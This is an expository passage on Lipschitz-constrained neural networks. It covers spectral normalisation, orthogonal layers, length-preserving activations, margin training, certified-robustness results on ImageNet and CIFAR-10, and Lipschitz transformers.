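Yoshida and Miyato penalized spectral norms to improve accuracy on new images. With batches of 4,096 images, the penalty gave the best test accuracy on all four combinations of network and dataset. A DenseNet classifier on CIFAR-100 reached 69.7%, compared with 67.1% for weight decay and 63.9% for no penalty. With batches of 64, weight decay was slightly better on two of the four combinations. Moderate control of the spectral norm need not reduce accuracy, but a penalty does not guarantee any particular bound.

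Spectral normalisation sets every layer's norm to 1 by replacing each weight matrix $W$ with $W/\|W\|$ throughout training. In *Spectral Normalization for Generative Adversarial Networks*, Miyato, Kataoka and colleagues (2018) applied it to these networks, in which a generator makes images and a discriminator learns to tell them from real ones. If the discriminator separates the two perfectly, its gradient can vanish, and the generator then stops learning.

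An older technique, weight normalisation, fixes the length of each row of the matrix and so fixes the sum of the squared singular values. The layer can then stretch one direction more only by stretching others less, and it stretches most when only one singular value is nonzero. In that case, the discriminator relies on very few features. Dividing the matrix by its spectral norm avoids this trade-off because it sets the largest singular value to 1 and lets the others be anything up to 1.

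Both papers compute the norm of a convolutional layer from the reshaped kernel. This can underestimate the norm by a factor of up to 3 for 3 by 3 filters, so a discriminator with a nominal bound of 1 may have a much larger actual bound. The error seems to do no harm in image generation, but it would matter for a certificate. In *Why Spectral Normalization Stabilizes GANs*, Lin, Sekar and Fanti (2020) attribute the success of spectral normalization to its control of exploding and vanishing gradients. They note that stricter versions, including that of Gouk and colleagues, perform poorly without tuning.

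### Orthogonal layers

After division by its norm, $W_1$ has singular values 1 and 1/3. It still shrinks some perturbations to a third of their length, and the product bound for a stack of such layers is still loose unless their most-stretched directions line up. Orthogonal matrices avoid this problem because all their singular values are 1, so they stretch every direction equally and alignment doesn't matter. A product of orthogonal matrices is also orthogonal, so without activation functions the product bound is exact at any depth. For a non-square matrix, the corresponding condition is that its rows or its columns are perpendicular and have length 1. A layer with fewer outputs than inputs still maps some nonzero perturbations to zero.

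One way to approach orthogonality is to penalise $\|W^\top W - I\|_F^2$. With a suitable step size, a gradient step on this penalty is

$$W \leftarrow W\big(I + \tfrac12(I - W^\top W)\big),$$

which changes each singular value $\sigma$ to $\sigma(3 - \sigma^2)/2$. Starting from the rescaled $W_1$, the smaller singular value goes from 0.333 to 0.481, 0.666, 0.852, 0.969 and 0.999, while the larger stays at 1. The limit is a rotation by 26.6 degrees, the orthogonal matrix closest to $W_1$. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, point out that these steps are exactly a known orthogonalisation algorithm, which Björck and Bowie published in 1971. During training, however, the penalty competes with the loss, and there is time for only a few steps per update, so the weights end up only nearly orthogonal.

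A second approach trains unconstrained parameters and converts them into an orthogonal weight matrix by a fixed formula. For any square matrix $\theta$, the matrix exponential $\exp(\theta - \theta^\top)$ is orthogonal, so gradient descent can change $\theta$ freely and the weight matrix stays orthogonal. In two dimensions, the only nonzero entries of $\theta - \theta^\top$ are a number $a$ and its negative, and the exponential is a rotation by angle $a$. For convolutions with wrapped edges, the same formula can be applied to the small matrix at each frequency, but every layer needs a Fourier transform and its inverse.

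The third approach takes each training step along the surface of orthogonal matrices. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) multiply the current matrix by the exponential of a small update. Because the update is small, two to four terms beyond the identity usually approximate the exponential well. The approximation errors accumulate, so once per pass through the data they reset each matrix to the nearest orthogonal one. This reduces computation enough to use orthogonal layers in networks with billions of weights.

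### Activations that preserve length

ReLU, however, discards small changes to hidden units with negative pre-activations. If two units have pre-activations 3 and $-1$, ReLU outputs $(3, 0)$, and a small change to the second unit disappears. The gradient loses its second component too during backpropagation. *Sorting Out Lipschitz Function Approximation* (Anil, Lucas and Grosse, 2018) proves a result about networks with one output, weight matrices of spectral norm at most 1, and ReLU or any other activation that acts on each unit separately, never decreases and has slope at most 1. If the gradient of such a network has length 1 almost everywhere, the network computes a linear function.

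Their remedy, GroupSort, divides the units into groups and sorts the values within each group. With groups of two it is called MaxMin, because it outputs the larger value and then the smaller. MaxMin turns both $(3, -1)$ and $(-1, 3)$ into $(3, -1)$. When the input changes slightly, MaxMin either keeps the two components of the change in order or swaps them, so the length of the change stays the same. The function is nonlinear because the input determines whether the values are swapped.

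The absolute value function shows the difference between MaxMin and ReLU. Let the first layer compute $(x, -x)/\sqrt2$, which has norm 1. MaxMin sorts this into $(|x|, -|x|)/\sqrt2$, and a last layer with weights $(1, -1)/\sqrt2$, also of norm 1, gives $|x|$. The product bound is 1, which is exact. ReLU gives $|x|/\sqrt2$ on one unit and 0 on the other, so a last layer of norm 1 that weights both units equally gives at most $|x|/2$. This network needs a bound of 2 to compute $|x|$ with ReLU.

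Anil and colleagues tested activations and weight limits separately by training networks to estimate the Wasserstein distance between two sets of images. This distance measures how far apart the sets are and equals the largest gap that any 1-Lipschitz function can create between its average outputs on them. Each trained network gives a lower bound on the distance, so a higher estimate means the network makes better use of its Lipschitz limit. The table shows the results for real and generated digits.

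| Activation | Weights divided by spectral norm | Orthonormal weights |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.95 | 1.40 |
| MaxMin | 1.36 | 2.16 |

Either change helps by itself, and the two together more than double the estimate. In another test, Anil and colleagues trained digit classifiers with a bound of 10. The largest Jacobian norm they measured was about 8 for the ReLU network and much closer to 10 for the GroupSort network. Under tight limits, some units in ReLU networks were on for every training image and so contributed nothing nonlinear. In the worst case, this was true of about 10% of the units.

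### What norm limits prevent a network from expressing

Huster, Chiang and Chadha (2018), in *Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples*, had already raised this objection to the whole approach. They measure how much a function of one variable bends by adding the sizes of all the changes in its slope to the absolute values of its slopes at the far left and far right. For $|x|$, the slope changes by 2 and the end slopes are $-1$ and 1, so the total is 4.

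Let a function's total be the sum of the absolute changes in its slope over an interval, with the slope counted as zero outside the interval. A linear function with slope 1 then has a total of 2. Applying ReLU cannot increase a function's total, and the total of a weighted sum of functions is at most the sum of their totals, each multiplied by the absolute value of its weight. So a ReLU network whose product bound in the $\ell^\infty$ norm is $k$ has a total of at most $2k$ along any line through the input space on which no coordinate changes faster than the position along the line. Since $|x|$ has a total of 4, no ReLU network can compute it with a bound below 2, whatever its depth. The slope of $\sin x$ changes by 4 in every period, so a close approximation over $n$ periods needs a bound of about $2n$, although the Lipschitz constant of $\sin x$ is 1.

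Huster and colleagues say that the limit carries over to the Euclidean norm because $\|W\|_2 \le \|W\|_\infty$, but that inequality is false in general. For example, a column of two ones has a Euclidean norm of $\sqrt2$ and an $\ell^\infty$ norm of 1. Still, Anil and colleagues' theorem shows that a ReLU network with a Euclidean product bound of 1 can't compute $|x|$ exactly.

The objection applies to ReLU networks combined with the product bound, and changing either the activation or the bound weakens it. Huster and colleagues themselves show that bounding both layers of the ReLU network for $|x|$ together gives exactly 1, though this kind of bound still fails for oscillating functions. Changing the activation helps more. Anil and colleagues prove that GroupSort networks with limited weights can approximate any 1-Lipschitz function with one output, if the limits on all layers after the first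 use the $\ell^\infty$ norm. They left the purely Euclidean case open.

ReLU can also stay if the layers are residual. In 2022 Meunier and colleagues introduced a block that computes

$$x - \frac{2}{\|W\|^2}\,W^\top\,\mathrm{ReLU}(Wx + b) .$$

The block's Jacobian is the identity minus a symmetric matrix with eigenvalues between 0 and 2, so the Jacobian's eigenvalues lie between $-1$ and 1 and the block is 1-Lipschitz. Adding the Lipschitz constants of the two paths would give a bound of 3. With one input, $W = 1$ and $b = 0$, the block computes $x - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x) = -|x|$. A plain ReLU network could not compute this function with a bound of 1. *Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets* (2025) proves that residual ReLU networks of this general kind can approximate any 1-Lipschitz function with one output on a bounded region. Brau and colleagues know of no such theorem for several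 outputs measured in Euclidean length, as in a classifier.

These theorems do not specify how large the network must be. *Limitations of Piecewise Linearity for Efficient Robustness Certification* (2023) argues that piecewise linear networks, including ReLU and GroupSort networks, may need many more parameters for tight certification. It recommends smooth activations that preserve the gradient's length.

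A classifier can have both a small Lipschitz constant and high accuracy. If examples of different classes are always more than $c$ apart, a function with Lipschitz constant $2/c$ can classify all of them correctly with a certified radius of $c/2$. Huster and colleagues construct such a function from the distance to the nearest example of each class. By their measurements, 95% of images could have a radius of about 2.0 on MNIST and 2.3 on CIFAR-10. But this function memorises its examples and would probably do badly on new images, so the difficulty is in learning one that also generalises.

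### Training for margin

A network with a bound of 1 can still have tiny margins, so the training loss must encourage large ones. A common method subtracts $\sqrt2\,L\varepsilon$ from the correct class's score before computing the loss, where $\varepsilon$ is the desired radius. The loss is then low only if the correct class's original score exceeds every other score by more than $\sqrt2\,L\varepsilon$, the margin needed for certification. Another method, GloRo, adds an extra class whose score is the runner-up's plus $\sqrt2\,L\varepsilon$. This class scores highest exactly when the image can't be certified at radius $\varepsilon$, so ordinary classification training pushes the network toward predictions that can be certified.

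Brau and colleagues compare an ordinary ResNet-56 with a 1-Lipschitz classifier near one CIFAR-10 image. The ordinary network has a margin of 10.2 at the image, but the margin falls to zero within a distance of about 0.07. The 1-Lipschitz network's prediction for the same image is certified not to change within a radius of 0.24.

Other methods replace the product bound in the loss with a tighter one. *Certified Robustness via Dynamic Margin Maximization and Improved Lipschitz Regularization* bounds the Lipschitz constant of the difference between each pair of class scores, using a formula that is easy to differentiate and provably tighter than the product. This takes a lot of computation when the network is very deep or there are many classes.

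### Certified accuracy on images

In LipNeXt, every factor in the product bound is 1. Each block multiplies the channels at every pixel by an orthogonal matrix, moves some channels one pixel up, down, left or right, and multiplies by the transpose of the first matrix. It then applies a second orthogonal matrix and an activation that takes the absolute value of some channels and leaves the rest unchanged. These steps all preserve the length of a small change.

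The shifts replace convolutions. Hu and colleagues prove that if the image wraps around at its edges, a single-channel convolution preserves all distances only if its filter has exactly one non-zero entry, equal to 1 or $-1$. Such a filter shifts the image, and reverses its sign if the entry is $-1$.

The table gives results on ImageNet, which has a thousand classes. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and certifies at the stated radius. LiResNet and BRONet are earlier networks with Lipschitz bounds.

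| Network | Parameters | Extra generated images | Radius 1: clean / certified | Radius 36/255: clean / certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 51 million | no | 18.8% / 14.2% | 45.6% / 35.0% |
| BRONet | 86 million | no | not reported | 49.3% / 37.6% |
| BRONet | 86 million | yes | not reported | 52.3% / 40.7% |
| LipNeXt | 1 billion | no | 40.2% / 21.1% | 55.9% / 40.3% |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | no | 41.0% / 22.4% | 57.0% / 41.2% |

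At radius 1, LipNeXt certifies 8.2 percentage points more images than LiResNet, which has about a fortieth as many parameters. At radius 36/255 (about 0.14), LipNeXt leads BRONet by 3.6 points, but by only 0.5 points if BRONet also trains on generated images.

This training greatly reduces clean accuracy. Hu and colleagues train a separate network for each radius, and the network for radius 1 is 16 percentage points less accurate on clean images than the one for radius 0.14. ResNet-50, an ordinary classifier with about 25 million parameters, classifies roughly 76% of images correctly. A radius of 1 is still small for a 224 by 224 colour image. A perturbation of that size, spread evenly, changes each colour value by about two thirds of a brightness step. The radius is nevertheless about 110,000 times the one that the product bound gave for the original AlexNet at a margin of 10.

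Certified accuracy keeps improving as networks get larger, mainly when they get wider. On a subset of 400 ImageNet classes, increasing the width from 1,024 to 4,096 at a depth of 32 raised certified accuracy at radius 1 from 22.9% to 30.0%. Increasing the depth from 32 to 128 at a width of 2,048 raised it only from 26.2% to 26.8%.

On small datasets, the number of training images limits certified accuracy. When Hu and colleagues enlarged LipNeXt for CIFAR-10 without adding data, clean accuracy rose but certified accuracy fell. When trained with generated images, a 512-million-parameter version reached 92.7% clean accuracy, with certified accuracy of 81.7% at radius 0.14 and 55.8% at radius 0.42. Brau and colleagues cite Prach and Lampert's measurement that each doubling of the CIFAR-10 training set adds about 5% to certified accuracy. Brau and colleagues also caution that LipNeXt trains in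 reduced precision, so whether its bound is valid depends on rounding during training as well as in the certificate.

### Training on the plain product bound

Kuang and colleagues also use the product bound, but they rely on the optimiser to find a way to keep it small. Their activation turns each pre-activation $v$ into two numbers, $\cos v$ and $\sin v$. The slopes are $-\sin v$ and $\cos v$, whose squares add up to 1, so a small change in $v$ keeps its length at every input. ReLU, by contrast, removes small changes when a unit is off, and tanh shrinks them where it is nearly flat. The activation is also smooth, as *Limitations of Piecewise Linearity for Efficient Robustness Certification* recommends.

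Using both functions also removes the need for biases inside the network, because

$$w\sin(x + b) = (w\sin b)\cos x + (w\cos b)\sin x .$$

The 100 sine units in the earlier network could cancel completely while the product bound stayed at 100, because the cancellation came from the biases, which do not affect the bound. In the new form, the coefficients of $\cos x$ and $\sin x$ add up to zero before the bound is computed, so the bound is 0. Each unit also has a trainable frequency that changes the function without changing the bound.

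Kuang and colleagues train networks to minimise the loss plus $\mu$ times the product bound. Every 200 steps they multiply $\mu$ by the ratio of the current bound to the target, so the penalty gets stronger while the bound is above the target. A large network can usually compute nearly the same function with many different weights, and the penalty pushes training towards weights with a smaller and therefore tighter bound, as their theorem on chains of matrices illustrates.

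They compared this with several networks whose layers satisfy a semidefinite condition by construction. One uses the sandwich layer from *Direct Parameterization of Lipschitz-Bounded Deep Networks* (Wang and Manchester, 2023). This layer converts free parameters into weights that meet the LipSDP condition, and can produce all such weights. Training therefore gets the tighter bound without solving a semidefinite program. Another network uses the convex potential layer, a residual block from Meunier and colleagues. The table shows the training loss on MNIST for four of the ten limits in the comparison.

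| Limit on the bound | Sandwich | Convex potential | ReLU, product bound | Sine and cosine, product bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $4.4 \times 10^{-4}$ | $3.1 \times 10^{-4}$ | $3.3 \times 10^{-3}$ | $5.5 \times 10^{-4}$ |
| 21.5 | $9.9 \times 10^{-6}$ | $1.3 \times 10^{-5}$ | $8.4 \times 10^{-5}$ | $9.0 \times 10^{-6}$ |
| 46.4 | $8.0 \times 10^{-7}$ | $3.6 \times 10^{-6}$ | $9.3 \times 10^{-7}$ | $2.1 \times 10^{-7}$ |
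| 100 | $2.1 \times 10^{-8}$ | $2.9 \times 10^{-7}$ | $1.5 \times 10^{-8}$ | $8.4 \times 10^{-9}$ |

The convex potential network has the lowest loss at the three tightest of the ten limits, and the sine and cosine network has the lowest at the other seven. An ordinary ReLU network trained on the product bound does slightly better than the sandwich network at the three loosest limits, but at a limit of 10 its loss is more than seven times higher. So the penalty alone is enough when the limit is loose, and the activation matters more as the limit tightens.

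The ratios make the practical gain look larger than it is. Cross-entropy loss falls roughly exponentially as the margin grows, so at a limit of 100 the lower loss corresponds to a margin of about 18.6, compared with 17.7 for the sandwich network, or a 5% larger radius on training images. Test accuracy was between 98.05% and 98.79% for every method at every limit. The networks had only 100 units per layer, and Kuang and colleagues did not report certified accuracy.

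A second experiment gave a clearer result using autoencoders, which compress an image to a few numbers and then reconstruct it. With a Lipschitz limit of 1 in a norm learned during training, the sine and cosine network had 12% to 24% less reconstruction error than principal component analysis, the best purely linear method. The other Lipschitz networks did not do noticeably better than principal component analysis, so their nonlinear layers had almost no benefit.

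These results suggest that the product bound can be useful when training controls it. The view that it is useless rests mostly on networks trained without regard to the bound, where nothing discouraged misaligned layers or cancelling units. When training penalises the bound, misalignment and cancellation take up room under the penalty that the network needs to lower its loss. Kuang and colleagues did not measure the true Lipschitz constants of their trained networks, so the evidence for tightness here is indirect. LipNeXt is further evidence that the bound can be useful, since its ImageNet certificates rely only on a product bound in which every factor is one.

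### Transformers

Results for transformers are much weaker. Newhouse and colleagues changed three components to make a finite bound possible. They removed the normalisation layers. They divided attention scores by the dimension $d$ of the query and key vectors instead of by $\sqrt d$, which makes attention 1-Lipschitz as long as its inputs have root-mean-square size at most 1. And they replaced the residual sum $x + \varphi(x)$ with the weighted average

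$$\frac{N-1}{N}\,x + \frac1N\,\varphi(x) ,$$

where $N$ is the number of layers. If $\varphi$ is 1-Lipschitz, so is the average, whereas the plain sum can double a perturbation at every layer.

They also limited the norm of every weight matrix during training. The choice of optimiser mattered because Muon, unlike the more common AdamW, makes updates whose spectral norm is at most the step size $\eta$. Weight decay multiplies the matrix by $1 - \lambda\eta$ at each step, which reduces a norm of $1/\lambda$ by $\eta$, the most an update can add. The norm therefore cannot grow past $1/\lambda$.

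Training with a small Lipschitz bound worked well in small networks. Two fully connected CIFAR-10 classifiers reached 45% accuracy, one with a bound of 15.2 and the other, trained with AdamW and weight decay, with a bound of 7,619. The classifier with the smaller bound stayed accurate under larger adversarial perturbations. A small transformer trained on Shakespeare's text, with a bound below 2, reached a lower loss than a published baseline, though Newhouse and colleagues warn that the baseline may not have been well tuned.

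The 145-million-parameter transformer for internet text could not have both a small bound and high accuracy, measured as the share of next tokens it predicted correctly.

| Limit on each matrix norm | Bound for the network | Training tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.7 billion | 21.2% |
| 8 | $10^{110}$ | 0.7 billion | 36.5% |
| 16 | $10^{264}$ | 2.8 billion | 39.5% |
| Ordinary transformer | none | 0.7 billion | 39.4% |

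Keeping the transformer's bound small enough to be useful reduced its accuracy by almost half. Matching an ordinary transformer's accuracy required both an enormous bound and four times as much training text. These bounds measure a change by the largest root-mean-square change in any one token, so they are not directly comparable with the Euclidean bounds for image classifiers.

Limiting the weights also let Newhouse and colleagues train stably without normalisation layers; training diverged when the weights were not limited. Brau and colleagues, writing in October 2026, consider Lipschitz transformers better suited to stabilising training than to certification, and know of none with certified radii comparable to those of convolutional networks. *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers* (2026) studies which functions such transformers can represent.
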